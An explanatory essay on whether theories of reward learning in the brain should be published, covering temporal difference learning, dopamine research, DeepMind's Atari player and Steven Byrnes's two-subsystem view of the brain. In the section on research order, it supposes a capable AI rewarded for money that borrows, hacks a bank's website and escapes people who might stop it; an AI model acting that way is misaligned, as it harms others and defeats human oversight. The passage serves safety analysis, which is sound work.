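# Whether neuroscience theories of reward learning should be published openly, given that they might speed up AI

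## What is a theory of reward learning, and why hesitate to publish one?

A theory of reward learning explains how rewards such as food, and punishments such as pain, change what an animal does later. Neuroscientists look for one because so much behavior depends on this kind of learning, and because faults in it may underlie disorders such as addiction. AI developers are also interested because many of their programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and comes to prefer the actions that score well. A few people in AI safety, which studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have therefore asked whether a correct theory of reward learning in the brain should be made public.

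Suppose a researcher believes she understands part of how the brain learns from reward, including how a friend's smile becomes rewarding and how the resulting signal changes the connections between neurons. People who want AI systems to care about humans could learn from her explanation, since human kindness probably depends in part on rewards of this sort. But a journal article would also reach people who want more powerful AI, and they could find in it a better way for machines to learn. Publishing may therefore hasten the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. If she doesn't publish, safety researchers can't use her work, and she won't hear from critics who might have shown her that she was wrong.

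Few people have published arguments about this dilemma, and neuroscientists in general are not debating it. Most of the discussion is in the writing of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, and of people responding to him.

### Reward, value and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores what has just happened to the learner. A sip of juice might count as 1, an electric shock as −1, and an uneventful second as 0. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers.

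Reward alone is a poor guide to action, because many useful things are not rewarding in themselves. For example, the sound of a bell is not a reward, but if juice reliably follows it, a learner that recognizes it as a good sign can move toward the juice before tasting any. The value of a situation is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come from there, usually with later reward counting for less.

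These estimates start out poor, and the learner improves them by noticing when they were wrong. The usual measure of the mistake is the reward prediction error, which researchers write with the Greek letter delta:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner was in, s′ is the one that follows it, and r is the reward that arrives between them. V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the two situations. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, made after the learner has seen what came next. Subtracting the old estimate V(s) gives the error δ, which is positive if things went better than the learner expected and negative if they went worse.

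Suppose that a bell predicts juice worth 1, and that the learner has heard the bell a few times and currently gives it a value of 0.4. The bell rings, the juice arrives and the trial ends. Nothing follows the juice, so V(s′) is 0, and

δ = 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6

The learner moves only part of the way to the new estimate, by a fraction called the learning rate, because one trial could be a fluke. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bell's value rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, from 0.4 to 0.46. On the next trial the error is 0.54, so the step is a little smaller. After twenty such trials the value is about 0.93, and the juice is hardly a surprise. If the juice instead fails to come on the second trial, when the value is 0.46, then r is 0, the error is −0.46, and the value drops to 0.414.

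The term γV(s′) was zero in that example because the trial ended with the juice. It matters when cues come in a chain. Suppose the bell's value has reached 1, and a lamp now lights up shortly before each bell. The lamp starts with a value of 0, and no juice comes between lamp and bell, so r is 0. With γ at 0.9, the error when the bell rings is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the lamp's value rises to 0.09. The learner has learned about the lamp before any juice arrives on that trial. It has corrected one estimate using a later one, which is why the method is called temporal difference learning. By repeating this step, a learner can trace a reward back through a long series of events to the early move that led to it.

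Animals do seem to learn from errors of this kind, and not just from events that happen close together. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first, however regularly the outcome follows. This fits the error account, because the first cue already predicts the outcome in full, so δ is zero and there is nothing to correct. When experimenters changed the size of the reward, learning about the second cue resumed.

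Midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine appear to carry a similar signal. In the early monkey recordings that Dudhabhate and Costa review, 55 to 80 percent of these neurons fired more when an unexpected reward came, fired as usual when an expected one came, and fired less when an expected one failed to come. Other laboratories have repeated the finding many times. But many dopamine neurons behave differently, and the signal may not concern reward alone. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release also tracked rats' prediction errors as they learned to predict neutral cues with no reward attached.

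### What the formula leaves open

Someone who knows the formula for δ still lacks most of what they would need to build an animal or a capable machine. A full theory of reward learning would have to fill two large remaining gaps.

One gap in the theory is how the brain computes the reward, r. The example above set the reward for juice to 1, but in a real monkey, some brain circuit has to register that the liquid on the tongue is sweet, that the body is short of water, and how good the juice therefore is. People also find praise rewarding and humiliation painful, and it is much less clear what computes the reward there, since neither touches the tongue or the skin. Programmers fill the same gap by hand. They can write a line of code that gives 1 for winning a chess game and 0 for losing, but they have no comparable line for honesty.

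The other gap is how the learner uses δ to improve its estimates. In the example, the learner added 0.06 to a single stored number. A brain or a large AI program computes its estimates using a network with an enormous number of adjustable connections, rather than storing a separate number for each situation. Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026, puts the number of adjustable parameters in the brain in the billions or trillions. An error of 0.6 shows that the estimate was too low, but the learner also needs a rule for which connections to change and by how much. That rule is the learning algorithm. A complete description of it would also cover how the network comes to recognize the same bell in a different room, and how it uses what it has learned to plan.

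The two gaps are fairly independent. Byrnes points out that in machine learning the same algorithm can become very good at chess or very good at Go, depending on its reward signal and data. He tells a similar story about animals, which he admits is oversimplified: a squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in roughly the same way, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards winning status.

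### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes goes further and proposes where in the brain each part is located. He calls the larger part the Learning Subsystem. It takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. He thinks these regions learn from scratch within a lifetime. The genome supplies their general layout and learning algorithms, but the connections begin at more or less random strengths, and the output is useless to the animal until experience improves it.

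He calls the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. On his account, it holds a large collection of inborn, species-specific rules rather than learning from scratch. He compares these rules to the parts of tax software that attach one form for California and another for large accounts. One rule might be that when the body is short of food, the subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and slows growth. The rewards that these rules generate are the innate drives, which together make up the brain's reward function. Some of the rules bypass learning altogether. For example, mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

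Byrnes also uses the mouse in one of his arguments for the division. A dark shape growing overhead usually means a bird of prey, and a mouse that needed several encounters to learn this would not survive, so the wiring has to be in place from the start. He argues that it cannot run through the visual cortex, because the visual cortex builds its categories from experience, and the genome could not specify in advance which of its neurons will come to respond to growing dark shapes. The mouse needs another visual system with fixed wiring, and it has one in the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks both systems are useful, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited such doubled senses as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

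If he is right, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to anything a person has learned, so it has no concept of money or debt. A wish to get out of debt therefore cannot be an innate drive and must come from some interaction between innate rewards and learned ideas. That interaction is much of what a theory of reward learning would need to explain.

All this is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says it is not original. He credits Jeff Hawkins, who wrote *A Thousand Brains*, and others with a similar picture. It also resembles the triune brain theory of the 1960s and 1970s, which divided the brain into a reptilian core and two later layers, and which Byrnes calls rubbish. He says his version avoids that theory's main historical error because he does not claim that the learning part came late. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems half a billion years ago.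 His case in the post rests mostly on anatomy, comparisons between species, and reasoning about what a genome could wire up in advance. A reader can reject his division of the brain and still accept the distinction between a reward function and a learning algorithm. That distinction matters for publication because Byrnes separately argues that one half is more dangerous to explain than the other.

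### Terms from AI safety

These researchers worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can work things out and get things done across domains as people can. Definitions differ, and Byrnes's excludes today's language models. He uses "brain-like AGI" to mean AGI that works by the same main algorithmic principles as the human brain, whether its makers copied those principles from neuroscience or arrived at them independently.

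Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while alignment research tries to make them pursue what their designers or users intend. A single result can belong to both. For example, an account of how rewards turn into lasting goals would interest both an engineer who wants a trustworthy system and one who only wants a system that does not give up halfway through a task.

The most general term for the danger is "information hazard", coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. AI safety writers often shorten the term to "infohazard". A mistaken theory of reward learning would fall outside the definition, even if it caused harm, because the information must be true.

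Two entries in Bostrom's catalogue come close to the researcher's case. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A development hazard arises when progress in a field of knowledge leads to new capabilities that have bad consequences, even if nobody set out to harm a rival. He lists neuroscience among the fields that may help the pioneers of artificial intelligence. But Bostrom also writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

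Some writers find Bostrom's term "infohazard" too broad. The forum post *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* proposes keeping it for information that a person would rather not hear for her own sake, such as the ending of a novel she is halfway through. The post suggests "exfohazard" for information that does no harm to the person who hears it, and may even help her, but damages society when many people have it. Its examples are the DNA sequence of smallpox and an imaginary recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials. A powerful theory of reward learning would be an exfohazard, since a developer would be glad to have it and any harm would fall on everyone. "Exfohazard" has not replaced "infohazard", and one commenter objected that people in biodefense already use the older word in Bostrom's broad sense and should be free to keep it.

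Dual-use research is research whose results can be used to help or to harm. The standard examples come from biology, where knowing how to modify a microbe can help one person design a vaccine and another make a disease worse.

Differential technology development means trying to advance protective technologies before dangerous ones. Applied to neuroscience, it would mean speeding up findings that help make AGI safe and holding back those that mainly help build it. Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective and which are dangerous. A country with a missile shield, for example, may feel freer to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies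 worth speeding up because it could help with other dangers, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would include it.

### What the worry assumes

The researcher has reason to hold back only if several things are all true, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. The theory is right, at least in the parts that a builder of AI would need. A wrong theory may waste developers' time, but it does not show them how to make a machine learn.

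2. Developers would use it. They would have to come across the paper, understand it, and prefer what it offers to the methods they already have.

3. Their using it would bring AGI sooner. For this the theory has to remove an obstacle that other people would not have removed by some other route at about the same time. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, and allows that it could come earlier or later than that. The assumption is that one publication could move such a date by enough to matter.

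4. Sooner is worse. The thought behind this is that people would use the extra years to prepare, above all by learning how to keep such a system under control. Byrnes holds that nobody can do this at present: in his view no one knows how to write any innate drive into an AGI, even one that sounds harmless, and be sure that the system would stay under control.

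## Has research on reward in the brain made AI more capable?

A theory of reward learning can speed up AI only if developers use ideas from the study of animals and brains to build better machines. They have done this at least once, when psychologists' work on animal learning helped produce temporal difference learning. Since then, most ideas about reward have passed from AI to neuroscience or arisen separately in both fields.

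### From animal psychology to temporal difference learning

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote that animals tend to repeat responses that bring satisfaction and drop those that bring discomfort. Some of the earliest work in AI used this kind of trial and error. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation in which an animal changes its expectations about cues in proportion to the gap between what happened and what all the cues together had predicted. This accounts for Kamin's finding that rats ignore a redundant second cue. But the model treats each trial as a single event, so unlike temporal difference learning, it cannot pass value back along a chain such as lamp, bell and juice.

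Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's work on reinforcement learning started from a theory about neurons. Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, had proposed in 1972 that each neuron acts to increase a local equivalent of pleasure and reduce a local equivalent of pain. Barto and his colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, whom Sutton joined as a graduate student, set out to learn whether this idea was new and worth pursuing. They read psychologists' theories of animal learning and theories about its neural mechanisms. Sutton and Barto then produced a temporal difference model of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns, for example, to expect food when it hears a bell. A few years later, Barto and his coauthors (1990) treated the same model as a method for solving engineering problems.

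Reinforcement learning came only partly from animal research. The idea of a value function came from control theory, where Richard Bellman and other mathematicians worked on it in the 1950s to calculate the best way to run a machine or process. Their methods mostly involved no learning, and researchers didn't fully combine them with ideas from animal research until the late 1980s.

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used temporal difference learning to train a neural network to play backgammon, a game with about 10²⁰ positions, and it eventually outplayed the best humans. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recount in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case.

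This history is the best evidence that explaining reward learning can make machines more capable. But the engineers used theories about behavior and a speculation about neurons, and they didn't need brain recordings to arrive at the formula.

### From AI to the reading of dopamine

In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague applied the idea to neuroscience, arguing that mathematical theories of control could explain the earlier recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) states that the dopamine theory derives from reinforcement learning research in AI.

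Neuroscientists did not welcome the theory at first. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected the initial study on primates seven times before it appeared in 1996. The theory has since greatly influenced cognitive neuroscience.

AI developers learned no new formula from the 1997 paper, because Sutton had shown how to use temporal differences for prediction in 1988. They may have gained some confidence in their approach. Adam Marblestone, who works on both brains and AI, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the match with dopamine helped to make reinforcement learning a solid framework. Such an effect is real but hard to measure, because it doesn't show up in the code and instead changes which projects people think are worth funding.

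### The Atari player and hippocampal replay

DeepMind's Atari player is the case that people cite most often as a success for brain-inspired AI. The program, a deep Q-network or DQN, received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimated Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and usually made the joystick movement with the highest estimate. It corrected its estimates with a version of the prediction error:

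r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The term "max" means that the program assumes it will make the best available move a′ in the next situation.

Neural networks tend to become unstable when they learn this way from events in the order they occur. Consecutive screens look almost alike, and the program's own choices affect which screens come next. If it mostly moves left, it gets mostly screens from the left side of the game, and what it learns there can overwrite what it had learned elsewhere. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stored its most recent one million experiences and trained on small batches drawn at random from them. Each experience consisted of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed.

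The 2013 version played seven games, beating all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. It averaged 168 points in Breakout, compared with the human's 31, but 1,705 in Seaquest, compared with the human's 28,010.

In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported a larger test in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They trained a separate network on each of 49 games, using the same design and settings for all of them. Each network trained for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, and was compared with a professional games tester who had practiced for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100, the program scored above 75 on 29 games. It beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games, but did poorly on games that called for long-term planning, such as Montezuma's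 Revenge. DeepMind also trained versions without replay, and these performed severely worse, according to Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) in *From Pixels to Actions*.

Replay mattered a great deal, and the brain has something similar. Neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire in sequence as the animal runs through a maze, each responding to a particular place. When the rat later rests or sleeps, cells that fired together on the run fire together again in fast bursts. In experiments, disrupting these bursts slows the rat's learning.

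It is much less clear that DeepMind got replay from the hippocampus. The 2015 paper calls it a "biologically inspired mechanism", and Kumaran and Hassabis use nearly the same words. Marblestone also treats the Atari player as partly an echo of the hippocampus. But the 2013 paper credits Long-Ji Lin, who had used replay to train robots with neural networks in the early 1990s. It justifies replay on purely statistical grounds: random batches break up the similarity between neighboring samples, and each experience can be used many times. According to *Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021), a review of replay in both fields, neurophysiologists found replay independently. The dates fit this account, since Lin published in 1992 and the recordings that established replay in rats began to appear in 1994, though there had been hints of it in 1989.

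Most likely, the method came from machine learning and the hippocampus supplied an analogy, though the analogy may have influenced what the team tried. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had studied the hippocampus as a neuroscientist, and according to Marblestone he gave early talks with titles like "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". Neither paper can show what the team would have done without that background.

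The same two papers show why citation counts are a poor measure of neuroscience's influence on AI. The 2013 paper lists 26 references, none of them a study of the brain. The 2015 paper cites at least seven studies or theories of the brain, although its replay method is essentially the same. Judging by citations, neuroscience's influence rose sharply between the two papers, when only the description had changed. The Atari player's clearest borrowing from neuroscience concerns vision rather than reward. The 2015 paper credits the design of the player's image-processing layers to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex.

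A later improvement to DQN has equally mixed origins in neuroscience and machine learning. The original DQN replayed all stored experiences with equal probability, whereas rats replay more just after a reward. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a DQN that replays important experiences more often, judging importance by the size of the prediction error. This version beat the original on 41 of 49 games. Mnih and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2013, citing a machine learning technique from 1993. In 2015 they cited that technique again, along with a study of hippocampal replay during sleep, and either source could have led an engineer to the improvement.

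Roscow and colleagues propose that AI systems could still borrow from the brain by generating their own replay samples, which could help them learn more flexibly. A DQN instead keeps exact copies of past events, which brains probably do not. They also recommend using AI systems to study replay in the brain, since a researcher can switch replay off or alter it far more easily in a program than in a rat.

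### From distributional learning to the mouse

The study by Dabney and colleagues began with distributional reinforcement learning, a method that AI researchers had already found useful. In ordinary temporal difference learning, a prediction settles at the average reward, whereas a distributional learner keeps many predictions, some more optimistic than others.

A prediction's optimism depends on how strongly it adjusts to good surprises compared with bad ones. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A prediction V that adjusts equally strongly to both kinds of surprise settles at 0.5. If it adjusts three times as strongly to good surprises, it settles where 3 × (1 − V) = V, at 0.75. With the opposite bias, it settles at 0.25. A set of predictions with different biases captures the spread of possible rewards as well as their average. According to Dabney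 and colleagues, this can at least double the performance of deep learning systems.

They then looked for the same pattern in recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain of mice. In one task the mice received a drop of liquid in one of seven randomly chosen sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microliters. As the drops got larger, the neurons switched from firing less than usual to firing more, but at different drop sizes. On the standard theory they should all switch at the same size, because they share one prediction. When the mice received 5 microliters, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. These differences were more than noise, because a neuron's switching point in one half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half, with a correlation of 0.58.

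A different task used three cues that signaled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 treated the 50 percent cue as significantly better than the middle of the range and 9 as significantly worse. By chance, about 3 would have done one or the other. Neurons with steeper responses to good surprises also had higher switching points, as expected from the arithmetic above.

The result is good evidence that dopamine neurons differ systematically, although most of the mice had too few recorded cells to analyze separately, and the tests within a single animal rely on the mouse with the most cells. It offers little as a source of new AI methods. Five of the seven authors worked at DeepMind, and they told other developers that the brain seems to use a technique those developers already had.

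### Dopamine research in 2025 and 2026

Neuroscientists still publish openly on reward learning, and their findings have made it harder to defend the simple picture of one error signal sent to the whole brain. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that groups of these neurons carry different mixtures of information about rewards and behavior. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found that dopamine release also tracks errors about neutral cues, which is further evidence against the simple picture.

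Other work supports the central idea. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues let mice learn by trial and error which choices would bring a sound and a burst of light-triggered dopamine activity. The stimulation was enough to produce signals of value in the striatum, one of the regions that dopamine neurons reach. This is what one would expect if dopamine trains the predictions made in those regions.

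*A ventral tegmental area GABAergic projection to the ventral pallidum* (Zhou, Yousuf and colleagues, 2026) describes a pathway whose activity tracks the value of the reward. As a mouse learns, dopamine activity shifts from the reward to the cue that predicts it, but this pathway keeps responding to the reward. Its activity is therefore closer to the reward r in the formula than to the error δ.

These experiments locate signals in a mouse's brain and test what the signals do. Engineers already have the error formula and can set the reward by hand, so none of the results gives them an obviously better way to train a network. A theory of how the brain uses the error to adjust billions of connections might give them one.

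### Scale and general methods

Marblestone writes that enthusiasm for brain-inspired AI peaked with the Atari player of 2013. By about 2020, he writes, many AI researchers had accepted what Sutton in 2019 called the "bitter lesson": simple, general methods that use enormous amounts of computing power and data do better than methods with detailed human knowledge built in, whether or not that knowledge comes from the brain. Language models seemed to confirm this, because they use the transformer, a network design that owes little to neuroscience, and they improved predictably as developers made them larger.

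Supporters of neuroscience can point to the 2015 *Nature* paper, where Mnih and colleagues present their results as showing what machine learning can do with biologically inspired mechanisms. The paper also fits Sutton's lesson. Temporal difference learning and replay had both existed for two decades by then, and the Atari team added a deep network that could learn from raw pixels, on hardware that could train it.

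The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The bitter lesson is an argument against copying the brain's details, such as the wiring of a particular circuit, but not against using a general learning rule that came from the study of animals, and Sutton helped to create one such rule. The lesson therefore gives researchers good reason to think that most findings about reward circuits are harmless to publish. It is much less reassuring about the rare finding that amounts to a simple, general algorithm, because more computing power would make such an algorithm more effective.

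### Do language models make brain theory irrelevant?

If developers can reach AGI by improving language models, a new theory of reward in the brain would do little to speed them up. Developers already train these models partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of the psychology of animal learning, but the recent gains from using it in language models did not depend on a new theory of the brain.

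Byrnes expects language models to level off before they reach AGI, and he thinks a method closer to the brain's will succeed instead. He is less sure of this than some other critics of language models are, and admits he could be wrong. One of his reasons is that the human cortex appears to use roughly the same learning algorithm for vision, movement, language and reasoning, which suggests that a single algorithm of the right kind is enough. Another, on Marblestone's account, is that he expects AGI to learn as people do, by building a model of the world, using it to try out actions in imagination, and updating it continually from experience, while a language model's knowledge stays fixed once training ends. The Atari player practiced for 38 days and the tester for two hours, which suggests that brains do have some advantage in learning, though the tester also brought a lifetime of experience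 with moving objects.

Byrnes also argues that people may be able to program the brain's method without fully understanding its biology. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he describes a group of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that biologists have studied for decades and still cannot fully explain. Its only function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. He thinks the cortex is similar: its biology may be hopelessly complicated, but whatever useful thing it does must have an explanation that people can understand and program. He thinks this could lead to AGI within a few decades, but he calls that view a gut feeling without much justification and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries.

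The crustacean example also weakens the case for secrecy, because anyone who needs a rhythm can program one without knowing about the animal. Brain research helps engineers only when it reveals that a function is needed, and they had worked out the need for replay on their own.

Marblestone describes an opposing view, held by many AI researchers, that a sufficiently large language model might already store enough knowledge not to need further learning, and might make good predictions without a separate model of the world. If they are right, he writes, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety. A reader who debated the point with Byrnes made a more modest claim, that a greatly enlarged language model might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes but still good enough to design a better kind of AI within a year or two. The reader also doubted that anyone could predict how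 the experiment would turn out.

Language models continued to improve through 2026 without reaching the plateau that Byrnes expects, which so far favors his opponents. This does not refute him, because his standard is a system that could found and run a company, or do innovative science, without people directing it. But each advance made without a new idea from neuroscience makes it less likely that such a system requires one.

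He has said that he generally avoids arguing about whether language models will lead to AGI, for infohazard reasons. Explaining what the models lack could help someone supply it. His silence is consistent with his principles, but it prevents outsiders from checking some of the reasoning behind the main premise for secrecy.

The question of whether to publish matters even to people who think Byrnes is probably wrong that AGI will come from a new, non-language-model method. He finds that many alignment researchers who do not expect this still give it a chance of more than 10 percent. At 10 percent, the expected harm from publishing a key piece of such a method is a tenth of what it would be if the method were certain to be the one that works. If language models design the next kind of AI, they will also have access to the published neuroscience literature.

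### Rocket parts and airplanes

Byrnes argues that this research can justify concern even if it has done little so far to improve AI. He compares today's AI systems to airplanes and a future, more powerful AI to a rocket that nobody has built yet. The first rockets will be far worse than airplanes, and for a while they won't work at all, because they need parts, such as rocket fuel, that nobody has invented. Whoever invents the fuel makes progress toward a rocket without improving any airplane. Similarly, a correct piece of a theory of the brain may do nothing impressive until the other pieces exist. Byrnes concludes that theoretical neuroscientists working in obscurity on models with unimpressive results are doing the most dangerous AI work in the world.

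Earlier ideas also took decades to have a large effect on AI. Replay was about twenty years old when the Atari player made it famous. Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex dates from the early 1960s, half a century before networks with a related design transformed computer vision. Anyone who had judged either idea by its effect on the best machines of the time would have badly underrated it.

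Temporal difference learning produced a champion backgammon program within a few years of its introduction, and replay made small learning systems faster from the start. In the cases that concern reward, the important parts showed some benefit on modest problems long before anyone combined them in a powerful system. This suggests that a piece of the brain's algorithm with no measurable benefit anywhere is more likely to be wrong or unimportant than to make AI much more capable.

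The argument also does not make the thin record evidence for Byrnes's position. Neuroscientists will produce unimpressive models whether brain theory is useless to AI or vital but incomplete. Believers in any unproven approach to AI could defend it this way. Byrnes's case is stronger than most of theirs because brains do produce intelligence, so a complete understanding of one would show how to build another. That makes the complete theory dangerous, but how much any one piece matters depends on how many others are missing, and he does not offer an estimate.

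His claim about obscure theorists is also in some tension with a point he makes in the same discussion. He says that an unknown person who correctly names the next breakthrough in AI is probably not creating an infohazard, because people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. The same should apply to an obscure neuroscientist, at least until someone more prominent takes up her work. But her paper would remain in the literature for others to find, so the danger might only be delayed.

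If developers reached AGI by extending language models, that would count against the argument, because it would show that they had never needed the brain's learning algorithm. It would also count against the argument if a complete model of that algorithm performed poorly. But either result would come too late to help a researcher who has to decide now whether to publish.

A theorist who believes she has found part of the cortex's learning rule can test it before the rest of the rule is known. She can build a small network with that part and one without it, then compare them on a task that ought to require it. DeepMind measured the value of replay in a similar way, by switching it off. If one supposedly central piece after another made no difference in such tests, confidence in Byrnes's claim should fall. He could still answer that each piece has no effect without the others, but each failure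 would make that answer harder to distinguish from the theory being wrong.

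## Which findings would speed up AI, and which would make it safer?

Byrnes thinks some research on reward is riskier than other research. The formula for δ doesn't explain how the brain computes reward signals or how it uses them to change its connections. He thinks explaining how the brain uses the signals would mostly help people build AGI, while explaining how it computes them would mostly help people give an AGI decent motives. If he is right, a neuroscientist can roughly judge the risk of publishing her work from which part of the brain it explains.

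### Learning in the cortex, motives in the brainstem

The findings that worry Byrnes concern the cortex, the striatum and the other brain regions that he thinks learn from scratch. These regions make up most of the brain in animals that behave flexibly. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* reports that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, takes up 87 percent of the brain in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 77 percent in certain parrots, 51 percent in chickens, 45 percent in crocodiles and 22 percent in frogs. Byrnes infers that intelligent behavior requires learning on a very large scale. A developer with enough computers can supply that scale but still needs the algorithm, which a theory of the cortex might provide.

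Byrnes welcomes findings about the hypothalamus and the brainstem, above all about the circuits behind social instincts such as sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. Neuroscientists have begun to find circuits of this general sort in mice. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on neurons in the hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant, so that a lonely mouse seeks company. This work would hardly help an engineer make a machine learn faster, but it might help one make a machine value the company of others. Byrnes hopes researchers will work out how some human drives function, edit them, and install them in an AGI. The editing matters because human social drives also include jealousy and the pursuit of status.

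### Why the order matters

Byrnes expects people to eventually understand the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the cortex. He would like them to work out the cortex last, ideally a very long time after the other two.

Suppose instead that someone publishes the cortex's learning algorithm next year. AI researchers want impressive results, so they will combine the algorithm with whatever rewards get it to learn. They can do this, and develop the resulting system, without knowing how kindness works. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might find workable rewards in a couple of tries, though he allows that it could also be very hard. He guesses that debugging, scaling up and training would add only a couple of years.

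The developers would still have to choose rewards, and the obvious choice is to reward whatever they want done. If they want money, they can reward increases in a bank balance. Byrnes expects this to work well while the system can only earn money in ordinary ways. A more capable system would find other ways, such as borrowing the money or hacking the bank's website, and it would have a reason to escape from people who might stop it. He predicts that developers would start looking for a way to build in something like altruism only then, and they might find the relevant circuits too complicated to work out in the time left.

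Jeff Hawkins, who has a similar picture of the brain, concludes that his kind of research is not dangerous. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which Byrnes admits may be a little unfair, Hawkins argues that a cortex has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Greed and self-preservation, on this view, come from older parts of the brain, which Hawkins is not trying to copy. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. He argues that an AGI will also need a source of rewards, and that the safety of the whole system depends on that source. This seems right, and it means that a theory of the cortex can be dangerous even though it doesn't cover motives.

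The argument about order is weaker if people can design safe rewards without studying the brain. Byrnes would not be surprised if some drive unlike anything in humans turned out to be very good for safety, but he says nobody has found one yet.

Byrnes also thinks neuroscience is moving in the worse order. By his estimate, almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. They are interested in the hypothalamus and brainstem mainly where these feed signals into the learning regions, as the midbrain's dopamine neurons do. The cortex may also be easier to explain. Its structure is much the same throughout, so one good theory could cover most of it, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits that each do a different job. Byrnes is giving his impression of a large field and doesn't support it with a count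 of researchers or papers. The recent dopamine studies fit his impression but are too few to confirm it. Most of them examine the error signal, and only the pathway that Zhou and colleagues describe seems to carry the reward itself.

### Three kinds of innate drive

Some rewards make a learner more capable, so the division between learning and reward is too simple. Byrnes therefore sorts innate drives by whether intelligence requires them.

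Many human drives do not seem to be required for general intelligence. He puts the social instincts in this group, along with disgust, awe, hunger and the fear of spiders. His main evidence is that people can have very unusual social drives and still be intelligent. High-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he says he has known very well, understand science and other people and can carry out elaborate plans. They can also say correctly what is fair or honorable, but fairness does not motivate them. He also cites a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels almost no negative social emotions.

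Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance or to design a better solar cell. Another would be a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to program it. He expects developers to rely on invented drives by default, and to include human drives only if someone works out how they function and persuades developers to use them.

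The remaining drives are those a brain or machine needs to become intelligent, and Byrnes's leading candidate is curiosity. The Atari player of 2015 did poorly at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must make many correct moves before scoring any points, because its reward was almost always 0 and gave it almost nothing to learn from. Researchers eventually got programs to win, and curiosity was central to their efforts. The basic idea is to add a bonus to the reward whenever the program meets something new. If entering an unfamiliar room brings a bonus of 0.1, δ is positive there even though the score hasn't changed, and the program learns to explore.

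Changing only the reward function can make a machine more capable, even if the learning algorithm stays the same. A detailed account of human curiosity could therefore speed up AI, although it would fall on the supposedly safe side of Byrnes's line.

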